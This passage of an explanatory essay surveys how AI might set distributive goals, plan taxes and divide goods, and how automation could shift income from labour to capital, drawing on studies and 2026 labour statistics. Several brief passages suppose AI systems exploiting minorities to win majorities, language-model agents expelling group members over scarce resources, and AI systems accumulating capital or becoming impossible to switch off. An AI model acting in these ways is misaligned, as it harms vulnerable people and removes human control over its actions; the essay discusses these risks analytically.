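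The margin over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and at the highest level of inequality the AI won only 47.4%, too close to half to show a real preference. Punishing free riders makes sense only where people have something to contribute, so the AI's rule offers little guidance for an economy in which machines do all the work. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win majorities could exploit minorities, and they suggest adding protections like those in law. They also reject "AI government" outright and regard their method as a way to develop policies, with elected people still deciding whether to adopt them.

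### Learning from what people do

A machine could also infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and the same experiment gives some support for this. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this AI paid mostly the three poorer ones. When real people played, the rich ones soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the AI trained on imitations of human behaviour, although the two AIs did about equally well when everyone started with the same amount.

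The main objection is that behaviour shows what people choose, which may not be what they want. A man who buys cigarettes every day may enjoy smoking and be choosing well, or he may want to quit and keep failing, and his purchases are the same in both cases. A machine can look for more evidence, such as whether he also pays for a clinic to help him stop. That helps a lot in easy cases, but the machine still needs a theory of which choices are mistakes, and such a theory contains value judgements. Purchases also depend on how much money people already have, so a planner that learned from spending would give nine times as much weight to a person with 90 coins as to a person with 10.

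Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their judgements of fairness may already resemble people's. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements with those of 150 people. In a typical question, four pirates divide ten items, and the respondent gets a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. The whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent, so an equal share would be $59, and the respondent must say whether $73 is acceptable. The models gave the same answer as the matching person in 55% to 67% of cases, when guessing would often be right about half the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models tested, agreed in 61% of cases, less often than a much smaller model.

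People also disagree with each other, so no model could have matched them all, but the models differed from people in consistent ways. They were stricter about envy, more often rejecting a division in which they valued someone else's bundle above their own. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while some people did. When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, the models mainly learned to give the most common one. A planner that did this would ignore everyone with a less common view of fairness, however well it matched the average. Each model was judging its own share, though, so the results don't show how it would divide goods among other people.

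### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligence should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would predict these wishes and act only where they largely agreed.

Suppose the richest person in the example supports A because he believes poor people are lazy. The machine might predict that he would support B if he knew how hard the third person works. It could then choose B on his behalf, although he would vote against it today. This approach also deals with the smoker's case, since the machine would follow the wish the smoker would have on reflection.

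But even much wiser people may not agree, and their conclusions may depend on how they became wiser. Someone who studies economics before philosophy might end up with different views from someone who studies them in the opposite order. No one could ask these wiser people whether the machine has predicted them correctly, because they don't exist. Yudkowsky proposes that the machine hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. That works quite well for a question such as whether to ban a religion, but much worse for distribution, because the goods have to go to somebody. If the machine holds back, it leaves in place the existing distribution, which favours some people over others.

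Yudkowsky later described the proposal as a goal for developers who could already align a superintelligence very precisely, so it was not meant as a first step. Deliberative polling is a modest version of the idea. Organisers question a representative group of citizens, let them study and debate an issue, and question them again. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the second set of answers describes a hypothetical public that has had time to think. Organisers could partly test an AI by having it predict how a group's opinions will change, then comparing the prediction with the result. Success would be encouraging, but predicting people's views after a weekend of debate is far easier than after a century of reflection.

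### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody could favour a rule because it helped the rich, the healthy or the majority religion.

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used this idea but reached different conclusions. Harsanyi thought people would maximise their expected welfare. With an equal chance of being any of the three people in the example, a person who measured welfare by income would choose A, which averages 43.3 against 40 for B and 33.3 for C. If each doubling of income added equally to her welfare, she would choose B. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position and choose C. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* defends a view between the two, in which everyone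 counts but the relatively worse off count for more. If the poorest person's income counts three times, the middle one's twice and the richest one's once, B scores highest with 205, against 199 for C and 180 for A.

Rawls judged a society by more than its smallest income. His principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in full, also require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A machine instructed only to raise the smallest income might close newspapers if that helped, which Rawls's principles would forbid. Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that principles of this kind apply to AI systems that help run a society's main institutions. Such systems would have to be publicly justifiable, respect citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst off.

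One objection is that the veil removes people's bias towards themselves but not their disagreements about risk, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. One reply is that real people behind a veil think about more than risk. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were really bots. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs before choosing.

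In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. After the game, the researchers gave participants a new position and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second and largest basic study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged behind the veil did so again when their new position gave them a selfish reason to switch, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so participants had nothing to lose by sticking to the principle.

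In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This gives the reply some support, but participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged may naturally say that it was fair. The fifth study is a further reason for caution, because the veil had no significant effect on choices when the options were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" and their effects were shown only in charts. Anyone using a veil to choose a machine's goal would therefore have some influence over the answer through the wording.

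Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises the total above it. With a minimum of 20, that rule would pick B in the three-person example. The experiments are better evidence that people care about the poor than that they favour any particular formula.

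### Machines that set taxes

Economists already have formulas for taxes that maximise a given social welfare function. The best known, by Emmanuel Saez, gives the tax rate on an extra coin earned at a certain income:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *e* measures how strongly people cut their earnings when taxes rise, and *a* describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top. *G* is the weight the planner gives to an extra unit of income for people above that income, compared with an average person. If *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.5, a planner that gives those people the same weight as an average person (*G* = 1) sets a rate of 0%. With a *G* of 0.4 the rate is 44%, and with a *G* of 0 it is 57%. All three planners have the same data about the economy and differ only in their goal.

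In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested whether an AI could do better than this formula in a more complicated economy. In their simulation, four or ten artificial agents collect wood and stone, trade and build houses. Each agent learns by trial and error how to get the most income for the least work. A planner, which learns the same way, sets income tax rates for each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Training the two together is difficult because every change in taxes changes what is worth doing, so the researchers let the agents get used to random taxes before the planner began to learn.

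In a very simple economy, the planner found almost the same taxes as the Saez formula. In the larger world it did better:

| Planner's goal | Gain over Saez with four agents | Gain over Saez with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, with more weight for low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The planner succeeded even though high earners learned to dodge taxes by shifting income from one year to another. It did better than the formula partly because the formula leaves out effects between people. When taxes rose on the most skilled builder, it bought less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who sold them lost income too.

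Here too, the result depended on the goal. The Saez taxes always beat a version of the US federal income tax on welfare weighted towards low earners, but the US taxes often did better on equality multiplied by productivity. This second measure is total income multiplied by an equality score between 0 and 1. In the three-person example, it is 50 for A, 85 for B and 99 for C, so a planner using it would choose C. With ten agents, the planner also set different taxes for each goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses this dependence and adds that the results assume people can respond to taxes only in ways that the simulation includes. The simulated people couldn't, for example, emigrate or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues themselves said that the system was not ready for real policy.

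#### Language models as tax planners

Later researchers replaced these trained agents with language models, which can play a teacher or an entrepreneur and give reasons for their decisions. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as a planner to set taxes for up to 100 simulated American workers. Each worker had an occupation, opinions about taxes and a level of skill based on census data, and chose how many hours to work. The planner used the results of previous taxes to adjust the rates. It reached 90% of the best welfare score when it changed them every 128 steps, but only 62% when it changed them every eight, because the workers had too little time to adapt.

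The Saez taxes scored higher than the language model's in the detailed results, although the abstract claims the reverse. With seven tax brackets, the language model's taxes scored 93% above the US schedule, while the Saez taxes scored 114% above it. The Saez taxes also scored higher with three brackets. The comparison favored them somewhat, because the researchers used the language model's taxes as a starting point for finding them. Still, it is impressive that a fairly small language model came close to a good solution without knowing the formula's inputs.

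The welfare score divides each worker's welfare by his income before tax and adds up the results, to give more weight to low earners. Suppose that an income of *z* gives a worker welfare of 2(√*z* − 1), one of the forms the model allows. A worker earning 100 then adds 0.18 to the score, and one earning 50 adds 0.24. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give a higher score if everyone's income fell by half, even before counting the effort they saved. A 93% higher score does not mean that workers were 93% better off, and a powerful planner trying to maximize the score might find ways to make people poorer.

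Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off than themselves. This is a small example of the majority rule that Koster and colleagues worried about. With 100 workers, a new planner took office almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each one's taxes.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, ran a similar test with 50 simulated households over 120 months. They report that their language model achieved the best long-run combination of equality and productivity, ahead of the Saez and US taxes. Their economy did worst without any taxes, with unemployment above 10% and very little productivity, whereas the untaxed economy in the simulation by Zheng and colleagues was always the most productive. The two studies measured productivity differently, and their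 households followed different rules, so each result may be correct for its own simulation. But a government considering abolishing income tax would get opposite predictions from the two simulations.

The households may be the weakest part of such simulations. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, and gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall, though economists usually measure this over months. Businesses hardly responded either when many more tourists came. Revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages stayed almost the same and owners changed only 0.3% of prices. Switching to a different language model changed every result the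 researchers measured.

This means that a tax that works on simulated households might fail on real ones, who would spend the money. It doesn't prove that the tax experiments are wrong, since they used other models and rules. Before relying on such a planner, a government would want to know whether its simulated households respond to past tax changes as real households did.

### Machines that divide goods

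If people have already agreed on a goal, machines can come close to the best division of goods. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) is a neural network that divides items which cannot be split, such as houses or paintings. It reached about 97% of the highest possible product of people's welfare and 96% of the highest possible sum. It also limited envy, so that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once a single item had been removed from that bundle. A much simpler method, in which people take turns choosing, reached about 94% of the best product and 92% of the best sum, so the gain from the more complex method is modest, at least for goods of this kind.

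*AllotNet* (2026) applies the same idea to humanitarian aid. In a test on simulated households, its planner achieved 99.4% of the welfare that a perfectly informed planner would have, while a naive method achieved 72%. With a budget of $12 million, it helped many households for a short time instead of a few for longer. But the researchers invented the households and specified what would help them, and they say the result is not evidence that the planner would help real families. The planner also spread the money across many small grants because of the goal they gave it, and another goal could have led to larger grants.

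Machines can behave differently when they write the rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let groups of five language-model agents govern a shared resource. They could fine members who took too much, transfer resources between members or expel someone. In the harshest version, the resource could not support all five. The agents expressed ethical concern throughout, but they still expelled others and sometimes sacrificed themselves. How readily they did so depended on how scarce the resource was and on a single sentence in their instructions. They were much less willing to expel anyone when the group started with reserves. Under such a planner, ample reserves might protect people more than its stated concern for them, and whoever wrote its instructions could decide who went without by changing one sentence.

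## Where income would come from if human labour lost its value

A machine planner could hand out goods directly, but in a society that kept its markets, people would have to buy them, and most people get their money by working. Total income consists of the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as factories, land and software. If machines could do every job for less, wages might no longer support workers, and most people own very little capital.

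### Why a cheaper machine limits wages

In a competitive market, an employer will pay a worker at most what she adds to its revenue. Suppose a hospital could recover another €200 a day from insurers by hiring one more billing clerk. It gains from hiring her at any wage below €200, and competition from other hospitals pushes her wage towards that figure. Now suppose an AI system can do the same work for €50 a day. The clerk can still recover €200 a day, but no hospital will pay her more than €50.

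When earlier machines displaced workers, they could usually move to work that machines couldn't do. A hospital that automated its billing might spend the savings on more nurses, and a billing clerk could retrain as one. If machines can do all work, including nursing, for less than people charge, the clerk has no such work to move to. Her wage would not necessarily fall to zero, however. If the owner of the billing computers could earn more by using them to design medicines, the owner would charge more for billing, and the clerk could charge more too.

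A falling labour share is different from falling wages, because a smaller share of a much larger output can still be more money. Consider ten people who all work for the same wage, one of whom also owns all the capital:

| | Before automation | After automation | After sharing 100 of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Income of each of the nine | 6 | 5 | 15 |
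| Income of the owner | 46 | 955 | 865 |

Here the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, and wages fall as well. If output had reached 2,000 with the same 5% share, everyone's wage would have risen to 10. At an output of 1,200, wages would have stayed the same, because 5% of 1,200 equals the old wage bill of 60.

Taking 100 from capital income and dividing it equally among all ten people gives the nine two and a half times what they had at the start. Restoring their old income of 6 would take only 10, or about 1% of capital income. Relative inequality is another matter. The owner began with almost 8 times as much as anyone else and has 58 times as much even after the transfer. (Whether anyone could collect such a transfer depends on taxes and on political power.)

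### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out the long-run effects of automation. He assumes that AI with enough computing power can do every kind of paid work, including physical work through robots. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, may be valuable, but growth doesn't depend on it. Machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human skill stays fixed. Any essential job left entirely to people would therefore limit growth in the rest of the economy. This means people and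 machines don't divide essential work as trading countries do, with each specialising in what it does relatively best.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the machines' computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of computing adds to output. Each worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace him or her. Suppose there are ten workers, replacing each would take 10 units, and *A* is 2. Each then earns 20, and together they earn 200. If the machines have 100 units, output is 400 and workers receive half of it. If the machines have 9,900 units, output is 20,000 and the workers still receive 200, which is now 1%.

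Wages thus stay above zero while labour's share of income approaches zero. Some people do supplementary work that machines could do but don't. They are no better off, because their wages must be below the cost of the machines, or firms would automate the work.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ and might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On these figures, today's computers have the combined processing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The limit he describes is therefore a long way off, unless AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

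Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, people in the zone have to outbid data centre operators for it. Restrepo accepts this, but argues that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. People who own no land might not share in that gain.

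Workers would also have to get through the transition. If the obstacle to automation is a shortage of computing power, wages adjust smoothly. If the obstacle is software, a breakthrough can eliminate a job almost overnight, and workers always take a pay cut when machines become able to do the last task that only humans could do.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, pay more attention to the transition itself. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, and machines learn to do harder ones over time. The tasks complement each other, as in a hospital, where better billing cannot make up for a lack of nurses.

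Two forces then compete. Automation lets machines replace workers in more tasks, while a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. A small version of the model shows how this works. Suppose there are *L* workers and *K* machines, a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do, and *m* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With a moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5), output is

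*Y* = 1 / (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²/*L*)

as long as *m* is no higher than *K*/(*K* + *L*). Above that level workers are no longer scarce, output is simply *K* + *L*, and a worker earns the same as a machine. With 100 workers, wages are as follows, where 1 is what a worker would earn with no machines at all:

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 300 machines | Wage with 900 machines |
|---|---|---|
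| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first and then collapse. Having more machines raises the peak and delays the collapse, but once machines can do everything, adding more does not bring wages back up. Workers then earn what they would have earned with no machines, and Restrepo proves that wages cannot fall below this level. The level is low compared with today's wages because workers today already have a lot of equipment, so wages can fall from 60 to 50 in the ten-person example without contradicting his proof.

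Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and some tasks always remain. Wages and output rise forever, with output growing at about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is much faster, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.
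- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same happens within five years.
- In the last, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office jobs, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, not from the model. The important difference between the scenarios is whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh give a good reason to think it does, which is that the brain has limited computing power.

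### Inequality without limit

If most income came from capital, a person's income would depend on how much capital they owned. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster.

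Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. If a town has two ambulance drivers, a third ambulance is of little use. As owners buy more ambulances, each one earns less, and drivers can ask for more. This has limited the growth of fortunes. But a self-driving ambulance needs no driver, so extra ambulances can keep earning as long as there are patients. In economists' terms, capital takes a growing share of income as it accumulates only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below one, but finds it plausible that AI will change this.

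A Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would gain little from automation. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares in public companies, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the coefficient for income could be something like 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

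Differences in returns would increase inequality further. Suppose one family starts with 90 and earns 10% a year, another starts with 10 and earns 8%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the poorer family's wealth has grown 47-fold, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 10% to about 4%. After 200 years its share is below 0.3%. Trammell and Patel's argument is about shares, and they accept that even wages might be very high in absolute terms.

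A family that starts with nothing would be in a much worse position, because it couldn't build up savings without a wage. Poor countries would face the same problem. They have been catching up partly by importing equipment that made underused workers more productive, and full automation would remove that advantage.

### Would people still pay for people?

People may want a human to provide some services even if a machine is better at them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If a society reserves enough work for people, labour stays scarce, and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

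Restrepo doubts that people strongly prefer work done by humans. He imagines an AI doctor that applies enormous computing power to a single patient, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from it because it lacked a human touch. Surely very few would. The argument is weaker for priests and football players, because people pay partly for a person to do the work. More computing power can't replace that, which contradicts Restrepo's assumption that machines can do all paid work.

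Some human jobs would probably survive, but the labour share would stay up only if people spent a steady fraction of their growing incomes on them. Trammell and Patel point out that capital can come to earn most income even if many such jobs remain, as long as customers find the machine-made alternative close enough. The customers would also mostly be owners of capital. In the ten-person example after automation, an owner who spent 180 on music and cooking by the other nine would pay each of them 20. They would live well, but their income would depend on that one owner's taste.

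### Bottlenecks that machines might not remove

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion that the economy could do without people. It argues that AI agents working without enough human checking would produce a lot of work that looks useful but isn't, so people will have to set goals, verify results and accept legal liability. This is convincing for AI whose mistakes people can spot. But a superintelligence's work might be far beyond people's ability to check, in which case a human verifier would add little beyond formal approval. Society could still require that approval, but verifying would then be another job reserved for people.

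Physical work may be harder to automate. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can be very hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour survives even with unlimited computing power if no finite amount of it can automate at least one essential physical task. If computing power is limited, it is enough that the task would need a very large amount. One such task could restore workers' bargaining position, and the pay for it might be enormous. But the result assumes that such a task exists. One may exist for decades if robots improve slowly, though it is hard to name a task that robots designed by a superintelligence could not do.

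A bottleneck also helps only those who own the scarce input. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, growth can stall and the outlook for wages gets worse. Owners of land and minerals would then benefit, though natural resources now account for only about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel.

### Would owning capital still matter?

Even if machines made food very cheap, people with no wages and no assets would depend on a government or a donor to provide it. A tiny fraction of output would be enough, as the ten-person example suggests. Some people think saving for life after AGI is pointless because the machines will kill everyone, sweep away existing property rights, or make goods so cheap that nobody needs savings. The last reason holds only if someone provides for people without capital. Extra capital would matter much less to someone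 who can already count on a comfortable life, unless it could buy things such as a longer life or political influence.

The forecast of unlimited inequality has a different weakness. Trammell and Patel openly assume that machines can replace labour and that governments don't redistribute much. Several other assumptions are easier to miss:

| Assumption | Likely result if it is false |
|---|---|
| Machines can replace people in all essential work | Wages keep rising in the work that remains |
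| People survive and keep control of the machines | Machines decide what people get, whatever the law of property |
| People, and not AI systems, own nearly all capital | The share of income going to people shrinks towards zero |
| Owners can manage their wealth through advisers far cleverer than they are | The advisers control the wealth in practice |
| Governments respect fortunes of any size for generations | Owners can lose everything to whoever holds power |
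| Governments don't redistribute on a large scale | Inequality levels off |

If all six hold, and the rich go on saving more or earning higher returns, extreme inequality follows almost automatically. It is much less clear that all six could hold at once. For example, if AI systems are allowed to own property, Trammell and Patel's own reasoning implies that human owners will lose out, because whoever saves most and invests best eventually owns nearly everything, and an AI system could spend almost nothing on itself. A reader's comment under their essay adds that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, which AI systems would be better than people at recognising. A law against AI ownership would help only as long as people could enforce it.

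Property rights have often failed to survive revolutions and conquests, and superintelligence could be a bigger upheaval than either. A share certificate is valuable only if some institution makes the firm pay its dividends, and a power station is valuable to its owner only if the owner can keep others out. Shares therefore shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of future income. Ownership would still matter, because people with neither wages nor enforceable property would have an even weaker claim on what the machines produced.

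### The American figures for 2026

The labour share in American business outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

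Most of this decline happened before modern AI. The economist M. Ray Perryman explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that labour's share was above 64% in 2001 and dropped substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. It has fallen quickly again since the beginning of 2025. Hourly compensation rose 3.7% over the latest year, but prices rose faster, so workers could buy slightly less with an hour's pay. Perryman also warns that income not paid to workers isn't all profit. About 17 cents of every dollar covers the wear and replacement of equipment, and computers wear out fast. After excluding this and taxes, he finds that owners receive 22.6% of the remaining income as profits, interest and rents, compared with about 17% in 2000.

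Jobs have become harder to find in the US. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, which summarises a report in Fortune. Unemployment reached 4.2% in September 2026. AI may be part of the reason, but the number of foreign-born workers has also fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, which would slow job growth even without automation. Productivity growth fell to 1.4% in the second quarter from 2.2% a year earlier, whereas rapid replacement of workers by machines should normally raise it. Goldman Sachs analysts suggest AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while raising productivity by 15%, and they also expect new jobs to appear.

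None of this is close to full automation. At the average pace since 2001, the labour share would take more than another century to fall to 5%. But the decline may not be slow, since Korinek and Suh's model allows for a sudden one. In the version with 300 machines, wages more than double by the time machines can do half of all tasks, then return to their starting level before machines can do the rest.

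## Ways of sharing the wealth that machines produce

A falling labour share would reduce government revenue as well as workers' income, because most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. In the ten-person economy described earlier, a 30% tax on wages raises 18% of output before automation and 1.5% afterwards. Even a 100% tax on wages would then raise only 50, half of the 100 shared out in the example. A government that wanted to share the machines' output would therefore have to find something else to tax.

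### From taxing work to taxing machines

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the main tax base to move twice, from labour to consumption and then from consumption to AI capital. The first move follows from the shrinking of wages. If *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

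*s* / (1 + *εs*).

If *ε* is 0.5, this is 46% of output when the labour share is 60% and just under 5% when the labour share is 5%.

While people do most of the consuming, a tax on what they buy reaches everyone who spends money, including an owner who has never had a job. It also discourages investment less than a tax on capital does. Suppose investors would build a data centre for a return of 5% a year, and it earns 12%. Economists call the 5% the normal return and the other seven points rent. The data centre is still worth building if only the rent is taxed, but taxing the normal return may deter investors from building another. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax rents heavily at every stage, including those from land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. They would tax the normal return only as a backup while people remain the main consumers. Rent and the normal return are hard to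 tell apart, since a high return may just be the reward for an investment that could have failed.

Consumption taxes also have gaps. A family whose robot grows and cooks its food buys little that the state can tax. An owner who earns 955 and spends 100 pays only 25 under a 25% consumption tax, and the rest of his fortune keeps growing. Korinek and Lockwood accept that capital taxes may have a larger role when inequality is high. OpenAI wants to start taxing capital more heavily sooner. Angelo (2026) reports that OpenAI's April policy paper proposes raising corporate taxes and shifting the tax burden from labour to capital.

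The second move, to taxing the AI's capital, would come if AI systems used a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more computers, because consumption taxes would miss that share. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting, since people can take more of the capital now or let it grow and take more later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. If the AI's capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, people take 48 and leave 1,152 to grow. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate in the same economy rises to about 11%, and they take roughly 130.

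The best tax rate depends on how patient people are and how fast the machines grow. Corporate income tax could provide the legal basis, although today's version largely exempts the normal return on investment because firms can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment. The model also assumes that someone can make the AI systems pay, which would be difficult if nobody could switch them off.

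### Taxes on tokens and promises about profits

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about a word or less, and companies usually charge for AI by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on these charges. At a rate of 10%, if a person in Argentina bought $20 worth of answers, the AI company would owe Argentina $2, wherever its computers were. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, and only to AI companies above a certain revenue.

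A company could evade a token tax by reporting fewer tokens than it sold, hiding the tokens a model uses while reasoning, or claiming that a cheaper model did the work. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model count the tokens independently. If that failed, the state would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. They admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably. Some AI companies also own the cloud their models run on, so they would be checking themselves. A customer could avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers, and Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips to find such customers.

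Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, because a more efficient model does the same work with fewer operations and so would be taxed less. But a percentage tax on the price of tokens has a similar weakness, because if greater efficiency halves the price, the tax halves too. The exemption for businesses also limits how far the tax can protect jobs. A hospital that replaced its billing clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used, so the tax would give it no reason to keep the clerks. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless favour such an exemption, because taxing what firms use in production would discourage useful investment.

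A windfall clause relies on a promise instead of a tax. In the version that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. With a threshold of 1% of world output, for example, a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little today because such profits seem unlikely, which is the main reason to ask companies to sign early. But a company can decline to sign, and one that has signed could move its profits to a firm that hasn't, or spend the money on more computers before it counts as profit.

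### Who would hold the machines

Once a government has the money, it can give people cash or ownership of the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. The table follows that order and adds public services and a share of computing power. The entries on who can stop payment are mostly inferences from how each scheme works.

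| Scheme | Who holds the assets | Who votes on their use | Who can stop payment | If a firm moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | The owners | Each donor | Donors decide whether to go on giving |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | The owners | The government | The state may lose the tax revenue |
| Universal basic services | Private owners; the state provides the services | The owners | The government | The state may lose the tax revenue |
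| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | The government or the managers | The fund keeps its shares and dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | The firm's board | Citizens keep their shares and dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Each citizen, over his or her own machines | Anyone who can seize the machine or disable the switch | The machines it leaves behind still obey their owners |
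| Share of computing power | Usually the operator of the computers | The operator | The operator | The operator may stop honouring the claim |

Philanthropy would support everyone only if the machines' owners policed each other. Each might give to the public every year because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho think a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end this arrangement. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

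Under a universal basic income, a government makes the payments instead of donors. Citizens can vote out politicians who cut it, but they have a say in the firms that pay for it only through laws and taxes. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton support a universal basic income. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might forbid people to borrow against future payments. Otherwise someone could take ten years' income in advance, lose it on a bad investment and have nothing to live on.

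Universal basic services would extend a Nordic welfare state to food and housing. A family with a guaranteed flat keeps it when rents double, while a family on a fixed cash payment may have to move. But the first family has less choice about where and how to live, and the government can close a service as easily as it can cut a payment.

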